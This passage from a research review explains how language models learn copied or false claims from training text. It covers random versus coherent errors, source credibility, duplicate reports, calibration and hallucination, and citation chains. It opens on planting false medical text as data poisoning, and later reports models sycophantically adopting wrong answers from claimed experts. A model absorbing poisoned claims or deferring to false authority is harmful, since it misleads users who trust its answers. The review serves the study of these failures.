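The planted text may also have been less rare among text on the subjects concerned than the figure of 0.001% suggests. If accurate text about a treatment makes up 0.01% of a corpus, false text making up another 0.001% would be about 9% of all the text about that treatment. A result at a single share can't be used to tell whether the number of wrong documents or their share matters, because in any one corpus a fixed share is also a fixed amount. It does show that a small share of the whole corpus isn't necessarily safe.

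The poisoned models did as well as before on standard language benchmarks. This is unsurprising if general quality depends on how much of the corpus is corrupted. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the text used to pretrain small models and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. They used perplexity, a measure that rises as a model's predictions get worse. The relative increase in perplexity, $\Delta$, roughly followed

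$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^a$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the corrupted share of the text, and $C$ and $a$ are positive numbers that varied with the size of the model and the stage of training. The damage therefore shrinks as the corrupted share does. Halder and colleagues measured overall quality, not belief in any particular claim, and they needed larger shares than attacks on a single behaviour do. A model can absorb a false claim about one drug while its average performance hardly changes.

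Alber and colleagues also built a screen that uses biomedical knowledge graphs to catch harmful answers. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between concepts, such as a drug and the disease it treats, so a program can check whether the links stated in an answer appear in the graph. The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful content (its recall). Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged content that was harmful (precision), was 85.7%. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives the precision as 81.3%, but the recall and F1 score imply about 80.3%. By either figure, about one flagged passage in five was harmless.

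The screen checks answers after the model has produced them, so the false belief remains in the model. The screen also depends on the graph being right. A claim planted by an attacker would probably conflict with the graph, but the graph might well include a weak claim that authors had copied from one another until the field accepted it.

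## When true and false versions both appear, which one does the model learn?

If half the documents give the true version of a claim and half give a false one, a model that only matches frequencies will assign both versions the same probability. A model could favor the true version if true statements were easier to learn than false ones, or if it learned to discount poor sources. Experiments give some support to both ideas, but neither effect offers much protection against an error that many documents have copied.

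### Random errors and coherent errors

Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the errors were random. For example, a step might end in 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another the errors were coherent, meaning that all wrong solutions to the same type of problem followed one false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c.

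Krestnikov scored the models with his corrected share, which compares the right solution with all the errors his program could have produced for the problem, not just one. If half the documents are right and the other half scatter evenly over ten errors, frequency matching makes the right answer ten times as likely as any single error, but its corrected share is still 50%. A score above 50% therefore indicates a bias toward the truth. The correction matters even though each problem came with only one wrong solution, because a model can't predict which of about a dozen possible random errors a problem will have and so spreads probability over several of them.

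| Model size (parameters) | Share of the right solution, random errors | Same, counting only the error in the corpus | Share of the right solution, coherent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the model gave the right solution a modest advantage over random errors, with 59.0% of the probability on one corpus and 59.4% on a second. Counting only the error in the corpus would have tripled the apparent advantage. Against coherent errors, the right solution got 48.8%, or 49.3% among solutions of equal length, so the model did not favor it.

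The smaller models' low scores against random errors don't mean that those models favoured false answers. On similar text with no false rule, a model with 3.5 million parameters gave the right solutions only 64.1% of the probability and spread the rest over answers it had never read.

Random errors remained at a disadvantage even when they outnumbered correct solutions. With four random errors for every correct solution, matching the training frequencies would give the correct solution a 20% probability, but a model with 86 million parameters gave it 36.1%. At least four errors shared the remaining probability, so they averaged at most 16% each. Coherent errors, by contrast, gained an advantage when they outnumbered correct solutions. When coherent errors made up 60% of solutions, models with 3.5 million parameters assigned the false solution a higher probability than the correct one in 72%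 of pairs. This rose to 90% of pairs when coherent errors made up 80% of solutions.

The kind of error also affected the answers that models wrote. Models with 86 million parameters solved 52.8% of test problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with coherent ones. This gap may overstate any preference for the truth, since a right answer can rank first just because random errors split the remaining probability among different wrong answers. Users still benefit from that split because they usually see only the first answer.

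### Why random errors lose

Krestnikov first explained the results in terms of compression. A program that predicts text well can also store it in less space. The rules of mathematics are compact and account for every right solution, but a model has to memorize random errors one by one. A single false rule is about as compact as the true one, so a model should learn it just as easily. By this reasoning, the more information it takes to describe a false system, the less probability a model should give it relative to the truth.

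He tested that prediction in two ways and then withdrew it. He first replaced the single false rule with two, picking between them at random for each problem. The right solution now won 79% of comparisons with a single error, up from 47%, but its share of the total probability hardly changed (47.9% and 47.8%). He then returned to one false rule and made it more complicated, raising the number of constants it stored from 1 to 64. In models with 86 million parameters, the right solution's share fell slightly, from 55.6% to 51.3%, although the prediction implied a rise. In an earlier version of the paper, he had mistaken the splitting of probability among errors for a preference for the truth.

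The version with one constant is an exception to the main result and shows that a coherent error doesn't always compete equally with the truth. Its false rule was simple and consistent, yet the correct solution received more than half the probability at every model size. The rule falsified only the first multiplication in each problem and left the later steps correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for why this error did worse than the others.

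Predictability fits the results better than compactness does. In a further experiment, Krestnikov scored the right solution against the same set of about 17 possible errors per problem, but varied the method for selecting which of them appeared in the corpus. Some methods were easy for a model to learn, and others were too hard.

| How the corpus chose the error | Share of the right solution, 474 million parameters |
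|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| From the sum of all the numbers in the problem (models never learned this) | 54.8% |
| From the last digits of three numbers | 48.8% |
| From the last digits of two numbers | 49.2% |
| From the last digit of one number | 43.4% |

The contrast between random and easily predicted errors held in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters. In a direct comparison with the predictable error, the right solution still had 65.1% of the probability, so the contrast doesn't show that models came to prefer the error. The low share in the last row might mean only that those models were less sure of the arithmetic.

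Krestnikov also tested ordinary prose, using 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. He swapped the names consistently in half of the training text, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. On paragraphs held back from training, models rated the original more likely than the swapped version in only 46 to 49% of cases. The figure was about 70% when he replaced each name at random, but this isn't evidence that models prefer the truth, because a random swap has so many possible forms that a model that only matched frequencies would rate the original more likely in nearly every comparison.

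### What copying does to an error

Wrong sources are more likely to mislead a model when they copy the same mistake. Suppose the Arden bridge opened in 1931, and four of ten documents give that year while the other six are wrong. If the six authors erred independently and gave six different years, a model that matches the frequencies in the documents gives 1931 a probability of 0.4 and each wrong year 0.1, so its most likely answer is right. If all six copied 1913 from one page, the model gives 1913 a probability of 0.6, and its most likely answer is wrong even though just as many documents are correct.

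Real citations show this kind of concentration. One wrong page number appeared 78 times in references to Kosterlitz and Thouless. The correct reference was far more common, but many claims about obscure subjects have no such majority of correct sources.

The conclusion that a model would fail to filter out a copied claim is inferred from small models and mostly artificial text, and it extends results from mathematics to facts that don't follow from a rule. Correct solutions in Krestnikov's corpora follow from rules that a model can learn from thousands of other problems, which is probably why they had an advantage over random errors. But a model can't work out that a particular bridge opened in 1931 from what it learns about other bridges. For an isolated fact, the truth may therefore have no such advantage for copying to remove, and copying does harm by making the wrong sources agree on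 one answer.

A false claim may fare worse if it conflicts with other text in the model's training data. When Krestnikov gave the problems added checks that a coherent false rule would fail, models with 3.5 million parameters assigned the right solution a higher probability in 70.9% of pairs, compared with 47.2% without the checks. The figure for 86 million parameters was 60.5%. He did not measure these results with the corrected share, so they are only suggestive. They fit the common-sense expectation that other text is less likely to contradict a wrong date for a bridge than a wrong law of physics.

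### Popular misconceptions and TruthfulQA

Misconceptions are the most familiar coherent errors on the web, because many people repeat them in much the same form. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) showed early on that language models repeat them too, using 817 questions that invite a popular but false answer. The larger models of the time tended to do worse, apparently because they were better at imitating what people write. Lin and colleagues concluded that finetuning models to do something other than imitate web text was a more promising way to improve truthfulness than making them bigger.

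That pattern has since reversed, and the most capable models now generally score highest, partly because developers train models to be truthful after pretraining. This training can change a model's answer even if the misconception is still common in its pretraining corpus.

*TruthfulQA* is still widely used. The UK government's library of AI evaluations included it in 2026, and Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, call it the standard benchmark for whether models reproduce common falsehoods. But they also found that its multiple-choice scores are hard to interpret. After critics showed that test-taking tricks could beat the original format, the benchmark's creators released a revised version in 2025 with one right and one wrong answer to each question. Namjoo and colleagues built a simple classifier that used only features such as an answer's length and its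 number of negative words. Without seeing the questions, it picked the right answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Negative words were the most useful clue. In a test about misconceptions, the true answer often denies the popular one, so a model can score well by choosing whichever answer contains "no" or "not". Namjoo and colleagues released a cleaned set of 476 of the 790 questions, on which the classifier does little better than chance. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) also notes evidence that TruthfulQA has leaked into training data. A high score on the benchmark today is therefore weak evidence that a model no longer absorbs common errors in pretraining.

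### Style and source as training signals

All the solutions in Krestnikov's corpora looked alike, so his models could distinguish them only by their content. Real documents differ in style and origin, and a model could learn to give some kinds more weight than others. Two earlier studies found that models do this to a limited extent.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and gave each of them two conflicting sets of facts, such as birth dates and employers. They wrote five biographies for each set, using one style for the first set and another for the second, and finetuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the mixture. They then counted how often the model gave each version the higher probability.

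The model favoured facts from newspaper-style text over facts from novel-style text 63.9% of the time, and over facts from social media posts 60.7% of the time. Scientific reports did about as well as newspapers. The model also favoured correctly spelled text over misspelled text 59.5% of the time. The preference was much stronger for birth dates than for employers. Wording the test questions like a novel left the results nearly unchanged, so the preference didn't arise just because the questions resembled newspaper prose. The preference grew with model size within one family of models.

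Li and colleagues suggest that models favour a style when text in that style tends to agree with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they attributed conflicting claims about the same people to two groups of invented newspapers. For some of these people, they added unattributed biographies that mostly agreed with the first group. The model then favoured the first group's claims about the other people too, even though they had no added biographies. When both groups had equal support, it favoured neither. The same method could remove the preference for newspapers over novels, or reverse it by giving the novels' claims nine times as much support.

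Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found a related effect with meaningless tags. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about those strings. The training text also included definitions, such as one saying that "xyz" meant Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two random tags. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers, and definitions with the other never did.

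In a second stage, the model read new definitions, some with each tag, but no questions that could confirm them. Afterwards, it answered questions about the new strings better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions. It first became noticeable in models with one billion parameters and was larger in bigger ones. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain why, when asked directly whom a string stood for, the model did better with definitions that had a completely new tag than with those that had the reliable one.

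Both studies used finetuning on artificial text, so the effects in pretraining could be weaker or stronger. In both, a source counted as reliable if other training text agreed with it, whether or not the source was accurate. This definition matters a great deal for copied errors, because a review article that hundreds of papers have copied agrees with a lot of other text. In the beta amyloid literature, this standard would probably favour the four reviews that most citation paths ran through, and count against the six papers whose data weakened the claim.

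Formal style doesn't help identify such errors either. The 70% figure for irrigation and the misquoted critiques of the Hawthorne effect appear mainly in journal articles, which are formal and carefully spelled. A model that gives more weight to this style would be more likely to learn these errors.

### Credibility stated in a prompt

Models respond much more visibly to credibility when the prompt contains both the claim and a description of its source. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on multiple-choice questions they could answer correctly. The researchers added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong answer and varied its stated source. The models chose the wrong answer far more often when it was attributed to an expert, a textbook or several independent sources than when it was presented only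 as the user's belief. The models also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%.

Models differ widely in how readily they accept suggestions. In a further test, half the suggestions correctly fixed a mistake the model had made. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of suggestions from users and 98% of those from credible sources, while Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% and 27%. Opus 5 was harder to mislead but also less likely to accept a good correction. Shapira and colleagues found that instructions meant to stop models from giving in to users made them less responsive to credible sources as well.

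In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a Gemma model adopted a wrong answer 1.3% of the time when the prompt described the answer's source as 20% reliable, and 58.6% of the time when the prompt described it as 90% reliable. GPT-5.4's rate changed comparatively little.

These effects look much larger than those of style and source in training, although the measures are too different for an exact comparison. One likely reason is that a prompt puts the claim next to evidence about its source. After training, a model can recall a claim without recalling where it came from, and a user's question rarely mentions the source. Synthetic document finetuning allows a closer comparison because researchers can vary the documents' credibility while keeping the claim the same.

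Models also respond to descriptions of reliability more easily than they identify reliable sources. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a real news outlet had given a different figure. They used 132 outlets whose reliability other researchers had rated. The size of a model's revision had a correlation of only 0.03 with the outlet's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Newer and larger models were better at resisting false figures, but no better at distinguishing reliable outlets from unreliable ones. The newest model tested was GPT-5, which is older than the models Shapira and colleagues used.

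The models had some information about the outlets. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked them to rate each outlet before revising their answers, their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published ratings. The models then relied on their own ratings to a fair degree. When they weren't asked for ratings, they mostly did not use this information.

Repetition can outweigh credibility even in a prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or product. The models generally favoured government sources over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media users. But when a table from the same social media user appeared twice, every model switched to that user's version. The repetition shifted the preference by 30 percentage points on average.

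Naming two social media users as the sources of one table, instead of one, moved the models' preference by only about 6 points, and they still sided with the government. Giving each user a separate copy of the table moved it by 34 points. The models were therefore responding mainly to how often the text appeared, and hardly at all to how many people vouched for it.

Schuster and colleagues reduced this effect but could not remove it. Telling models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition helped somewhat, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Finetuning a four-billion-parameter Gemma model to give the same answer whether or not a table was repeated worked better. This finetuning, combined with an instruction to consider the sources' credibility, cut the effect of repetition by 78% when a government source conflicted with a social media user.

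## Why does the model state the error with confidence?

A language model's confidence in a claim depends largely on how consistent its training text is about that claim, so a few documents that all repeat the same mistake can make the model confident in it. Pretraining has no step that lowers this confidence when the documents were copied from one another. Later training often makes the model even more confident.

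### Ten documents with one mistake

Suppose the Arden bridge opened in 1931, but only ten documents in a corpus of billions date the opening, and all ten give 1913. Write $q$ for the probability the model gives to 1913. The ten documents add $-10\log q$ to the loss, which is 6.93 when $q$ is 0.5, 1.05 when it is 0.9 and 0.10 when it is 0.99. The loss keeps falling until $q$ reaches 1. The billions of other documents don't counteract this, because none of them gives a date for the opening.

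Adding correct documents lowers the best value of $q$, quickly at first and then more slowly.

| Correct documents added | Probability of 1913 | Probability of 1931 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 91% | 9% |
| 2 | 83% | 17% |
| 5 | 67% | 33% |
| 9 | 53% | 47% |
| 11 | 48% | 52% |
| 30 | 25% | 75% |
| 90 | 10% | 90% |

A chatbot that always gave its most likely answer would hide most of this change. It would still answer 1913 with nine correct documents, and it would answer 1931 with eleven. It would probably sound equally sure both times, because web pages rarely express doubt about when a bridge opened and a model tends to imitate their wording.

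These figures assume that the model has learned the claim, and ten documents may be too few for that. In experiments by Christoph and colleagues, the fitted curves showed an accuracy of only 28 to 34% after ten sentences. A model that had not learned the date would rely on what it had learned about similar bridges and spread its probability over many years. Ten documents could therefore leave a model with anything from a vague guess to near certainty.

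A model that gives 1913 a probability near 100% can be perfectly calibrated to its corpus. Kalai and colleagues measure miscalibration by taking the set $\mathcal{A}$ of all outputs to which the model gives more than a certain probability. They compare how often those outputs occur in the training distribution, $p$, and in the model's own output, $\hat{p}$:

$$\delta = |\hat{p}(\mathcal{A}) - p(\mathcal{A})|$$

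Anyone with samples of both kinds of text could estimate $\delta$ without knowing which statements are true. Pretraining should bring $\delta$ close to zero, for much the same reason that Nakkiran and colleagues gave for the calibration of base models. Kalai and colleagues assume an error-free corpus, but a model trained on a corpus with errors can match the text closely and still be wrong about the world.

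### Twenty reports or twenty copies

An observer who weighs evidence would ask where the ten documents got their date. The likelihood ratio of a report is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose each report has a ratio of 3, and the observer starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 on the claim. Twenty independent reports multiply the odds by $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, which makes the observer practically certain. If nineteen of the reports copied the first without checking it, they would have appeared whether or not the claim was true, so only the first report counts and the odds rise to just 3 to 1,000.

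Many real sources are neither fully independent nor exact copies. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a formula from earlier work for sources whose errors follow a normal distribution with the same variance and a correlation of $\rho$. Together, $k$ such sources are worth

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Twenty sources with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about four, and with a correlation of 0.5 about two. Even an unlimited number with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth only five. In the example above, a correlation of 0.2 would mean that twenty reports raised the odds about a hundredfold, not 3.5 billion times.

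The same arithmetic limits what a user gains by asking several models. A second chatbot that also gives 1913 may have learned it from the same ten pages. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten models used as judges, so together they provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

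Next-token training has no explicit step that discounts copies. Twenty copies of a report add twenty terms to the loss, just as twenty independent reports do. Developers remove some copies before training, but they find them by comparing wording. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested how well this works on news. In a sample of 200,000 English articles, the researchers linked 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet, usually because both outlets had run the same agency story, had the same owner or licensed the same material. The true share is probably higher, because many articles' near-copies were not in the sample. The researchers then made their own copies of 200 articles. Their detector caught 92% of the copies they had lightly edited, as a newspaper might edit an agency story, and none of those that three language models had reworded.

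A better detector could not solve the problem completely. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no fixed rule can be right about both copies and independent reports if it uses only their content and the usual accuracy of such reports. Two matching reports look the same whether they are copied or independent, but they justify different conclusions. Real web pages offer further clues, such as agency credits, links and dates. A model might learn to use them if they improved its predictions, but the loss does not directly reward counting sources correctly.

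### Copies in a prompt

Some models do discount copies that appear side by side in a prompt. Metales and colleagues gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, supported by reports from invented news outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. The table gives the share of false claims each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three differently worded reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they share one source |
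|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, treated copies as confirmation and mostly ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro was not significantly more likely to accept a claim from three identical reports than from one, but it accepted the claim every time when the three reports were worded differently. With the note, it rejected every claim, including true ones. This was too strict, because three copies of a report are as good as one, and it had accepted 64% of the false claims based on a single report. It seems to have read the note as a warning about the claim.

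*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that most of the models it tested discounted exact repetitions much more than their responses to single messages would predict.

Telling a model to count each source once can help or harm, depending on the model and on how much the reports depend on one another. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports, three from each of two sources, and calculated the exact probability the evidence supported. In 744 cases where the reports' errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, and their answers moved further from the correct probability because the instruction made them throw away good evidence. GPT-6 Luna followed the instruction in only 165 of those cases, yet its answers moved slightly closer to the correct probability. Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse with the instruction when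 the reports were independent and better when they were exact copies.

During pretraining a model doesn't see the copies together, since they are usually scattered among billions of other documents. Metales and colleagues came closer to this situation by training a small model on a simulated stream of reports in which each false claim had one original and ten copies. A judge model decided which claims to admit to the training data. With phi4 as the judge, showing it only one report from each detected group of copies cut the share of copied lies it admitted from 57% to 33%, and hardly changed the share of true claims it admitted. This filter did not help against reworded copies. Repetition had little further effect once a claim was admitted. The trained model absorbed 86% of the lies about invented people when it trained on every report, and 83% when each claim was admitted only once. However,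 the training also replayed admitted claims, so the model still saw them more than once.

### Guessing a fact the model never read

A confident false date doesn't always come from a false document. Kalai and colleagues explain why a model would invent some facts even if every document in its corpus were accurate. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can know a person's birthday only by having read it. A singleton is a fact that appears exactly once in the training examples. Write $s$ for the share of training examples that are singletons. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate is no lower than

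$$s - \delta - \left(\frac{2}{W} + \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is the miscalibration, $W$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows, and $N$ is the number of training examples. A birthday has 364 possible wrong answers. With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20% and no miscalibration, the two correction terms come to about 2%, so the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time.

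The argument builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20% of the observations in a sample are of things that appear only once, then roughly 20% of new observations will be of things not in the sample. A model trained on such a sample will have no information about the answers to about 20% of questions. It could reply "I don't know", but a calibrated model does so only as often as that reply appears in its training text. The rest of the time it must guess, and a guess at a birthday has one chance in 365 of being right.

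The number of singletons indicates how many other facts the corpus leaves out. The singletons themselves are not necessarily the facts the model gets wrong. A model could correctly reproduce every birthday in the corpus, including those that appear only once, and still make errors at this rate on people whose birthdays are missing from it.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 statements about films. The share of false statements the models produced rose from about 0 to about 50% as the share of singletons rose from 0 to 100%. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples could reduce false statements by up to 40%. Repetition made the models overconfident in the repeated statements, so they reproduced those more often and invented less. This overconfidence helped because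 all the training statements were true. If the repeated statements had included a copied error, the same overconfidence should have made the error more common.

A model's answers vary more when it is guessing than when it is repeating a false claim it has learned. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates. A model that had learned 1913 from ten agreeing documents would give 1913 nearly every time. Asking a question repeatedly can therefore expose many guesses, but it makes a learned error look like knowledge because the answers agree.

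The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose also works better for guesses than for errors learned from wrong sources. They note that most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores best by always guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for such answers and one gave partial credit. They suggest telling models to answer only if their confidence exceeds a stated threshold $t$, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model with no information about a birthday should decline to answer. A frequency-matching model that had seen ten documents with the wrong year, 1913, and none with the correct year, 1931, would answer and lose nine points. With one correct document, it would still be 91% confident in 1913 and would answer.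 It would decline only if it had seen two or more correct documents.

### Invented references

The singleton argument explains invented references less well than it explains wrong birthdays. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors about facts that tend to appear more than once in the training data, such as the details of publications. But a model may not learn those details from only a few appearances.

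Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, asked GPT-4.1, without web access, for five recent papers on each of twenty topics in computer science. He checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were fully correct, 68 described a real paper with some wrong details, and 17 described papers that do not exist. Among the real papers, the accuracy of the details had a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the number of citations.

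In an extended version, *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), Niimi estimates that accuracy rises fastest at around 90 citations and levels off near 1,200. Above that point, GPT-4.1 reproduced references almost word for word. The model learned titles and first authors earliest, and needed far more citations to learn journals and page numbers. It could confuse even a highly cited paper with another that had a similar title and authors.

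Niimi uses citation counts as a stand-in for how often a reference appears in the training text, which nobody outside OpenAI can count. One of his comparisons also overstates the effect. On a scale from 0 to 2, references with more citations than the median averaged 1.245 for accuracy, and the rest averaged 0.725. But an invented paper has no citations and scores 0 for accuracy, so all 17 invented papers fall in the less-cited group and lower its average. Without them, that average would be about 1.09. The correlation of 0.75 is better evidence, because Niimi calculated it from real papers only.

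GPT-4.1 produced one reference that combined authors, part of a title and a journal from different real publications. A blended reference like this may have no single source that anyone could correct, unlike the wrong page number that physicists copied 78 times, which came from one earlier mistake.

### Certain errors without a false document

A model can also be confidently wrong because it has learned a pattern that is usually right. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people, each with a birth city, an employer and other attributes. They linked surnames to attributes and varied the strength of the link. At a strength of 0.9, someone's surname determined the attribute nine times out of ten, and otherwise the attribute was random. They trained small models on half of the people and tested whether standard methods could tell when a model was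 wrong.

The methods included checking the answer's token probabilities and probing the model's internal activity. Some worked well when surnames carried no information, but they became much less accurate as surnames became more informative. The researchers also trained models to answer "I don't know" about people absent from the training data, and this too worked less well when surnames were informative. Models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million. The training documents were all true, but the models had learned a real regularity and applied it to people who were exceptions or who were absent from the documents.

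Wang and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models, using factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. They measured how often the people and things named in a question appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as those in the model's answer. When this overlap was larger, the models rated their answers as more certain and repeated them more consistently over ten attempts. In the two open models, most detection methods were barely better than chance when overlap was highest. Overlap is only a rough measure of a learned association, and some of those articles may have contained the wrong answer itself, so this part of the study can't fully distinguish false associations from absorbed errors.

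Models can also give a wrong answer with high certainty when they have learned the right one. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six. It then asked them again after different introductory text, such as an instruction to be accurate, and the model got 3 to 14% of them wrong. For example, Llama 3.1 had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful.

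The models made between 9% and 43% of these errors with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. Simhi and colleagues set the cut-off for high certainty where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. The highly certain errors were more likely than other errors to recur when the introductory text changed, which suggests they were not just noise.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in more capable models. The researchers described one of two similar scientists and added a fact that ruled out the other. Error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37.2%, and models often chose the wrong scientist even when they could state the deciding fact correctly on its own. The paper attributes these errors to associations that are very common in the training text.

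Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, tends to make the model more confident in its errors. In the base version of the Mistral model that Simhi and colleagues tested, about 20% of the errors had a probability of 0.5 or higher. In the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a probability of 0.9 or higher. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, according to OpenAI measurements that Kalai and colleagues reproduce.

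However, the share of errors that counted as highly certain did not always rise. For Mistral, by the same probability measure, it rose from 17.6 to 22.4% on one set of questions but fell from 39.6 to 28.7% on another. Simhi and colleagues calculated a separate cut-off for each model, so a model that was surer of everything had a higher cut-off. A fixed threshold, such as trusting every answer above 90%, would accept more errors from the tuned model.

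The *HACK* figures leave out errors learned from a corpus because they cover only questions that the model can answer correctly. A model whose documents all give the wrong date, 1913, would never give the right one. Simhi and colleagues place such cases in a different category, along with confident fabrication, and do not measure how common either is.

### Citation chains and training text compared

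Citation chains and training text can both turn one mistake into what looks like broad agreement, but they do it by different means.

| | Citation chains | Pretraining text |
|---|---|---|
| What a copy adds | Another paper for later authors to cite | Another term in the loss |
| What gives a document influence | How often authors cite it | How often its claims appear, in what wording, and how often developers repeat the document |
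| Critical work | Authors can overlook it or cite it as support | The model reads it, but supportive documents may outnumber it |
| Route back to the source | The reference list names it | The model may recall the claim but not where it read it |
| Chance to check | An author can read the original | None during pretraining |

The comparison between an author and a model is closest for a claim that many papers repeat and few have measured, such as irrigation's 70% share of water withdrawals. The author sees dozens of references and the model is trained on thousands of sentences, but most of them repeat the claim without adding evidence for it.

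Authors can open a cited work and see whether it supports the claim, though many don't. In the physics papers that Simkin and Roychowdhury studied, authors copied an estimated 70 to 90% of references from other papers' lists. Still, a single careful reader can trace a claim back, find no support for it, and publish a correction. A model can't look anything up during pretraining. Its training data may well include the original, which many authors who copy a citation haven't read. Porter and Jick's letter could be in the same corpus as the 439 papers that misused it, but the training loss doesn't give the letter more weight than those papers.

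Models also have an advantage over authors. Authors have background knowledge too, but a model draws on wider reading than any author has done, and if it reasons before answering, it may notice that a claim contradicts something in the other documents it learned from. This helps little with isolated facts such as the date of the Arden bridge.

A corpus can also contain evidence that a field has ignored. Hardly anyone cited the six papers that weakened the beta amyloid claim, so they had almost no influence on the citation network. A model would still be trained on them if the corpus included them. It would also be trained on many more supportive papers, but the critical findings would have some chance of affecting its answer.

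Models write less critical citations than human authors do. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed citation sentences from 1,746 papers on language processing and had six models fill the gaps with real references. Of the sentences that had criticized or contrasted with the cited work, 12.5 to 31.1% became endorsements. The reverse happened to only 3.6 to 7.6% of supportive sentences. The models also chose papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors had chosen.

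This resembles citation diversion, but the models often cited a different paper, and in those cases they were not misreporting the original one. They also saw only the neighbouring sentences and a few details about the paper, and a person filling the same gaps might also miss some of the criticism. The result suggests that literature written with these models would contain less disagreement, leaving fewer critical passages for later models to learn from.

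No published study appears to have tested a model's answers against a mapped citation network. Researchers could take a claim whose network has already been mapped and check whether a model's confidence in the claim rises with the number of documents that repeat it or the number that contain data on it. An open model with a searchable training corpus would be best, because the researchers could count how often the claim appears there.

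The most closely related research concerns discredited papers. For *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025), Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues chose 217 studies that had been retracted or had other serious problems, all of which had attracted a lot of attention online. They asked ChatGPT 4o-mini, a small model, to assess the quality of each study 30 times. None of the 6,510 responses mentioned a retraction or a serious concern, according to The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*. The research magazine Horizons reports that the model rated 190 of the studies at or near the top of the scale. The researchers also tested statements from these papers that had long since been disproved, and the model judged them true in well over half of cases.

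These results fit the idea that a model learns a claim from the many pages that repeat it and misses the few that report its retraction. They don't prove it, because Thelwall and colleagues couldn't see ChatGPT's training data. They also tested an old model, and they asked it to judge each study's quality without directly asking whether the study had been retracted.

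## How far does an absorbed error reach, and does correction remove it?

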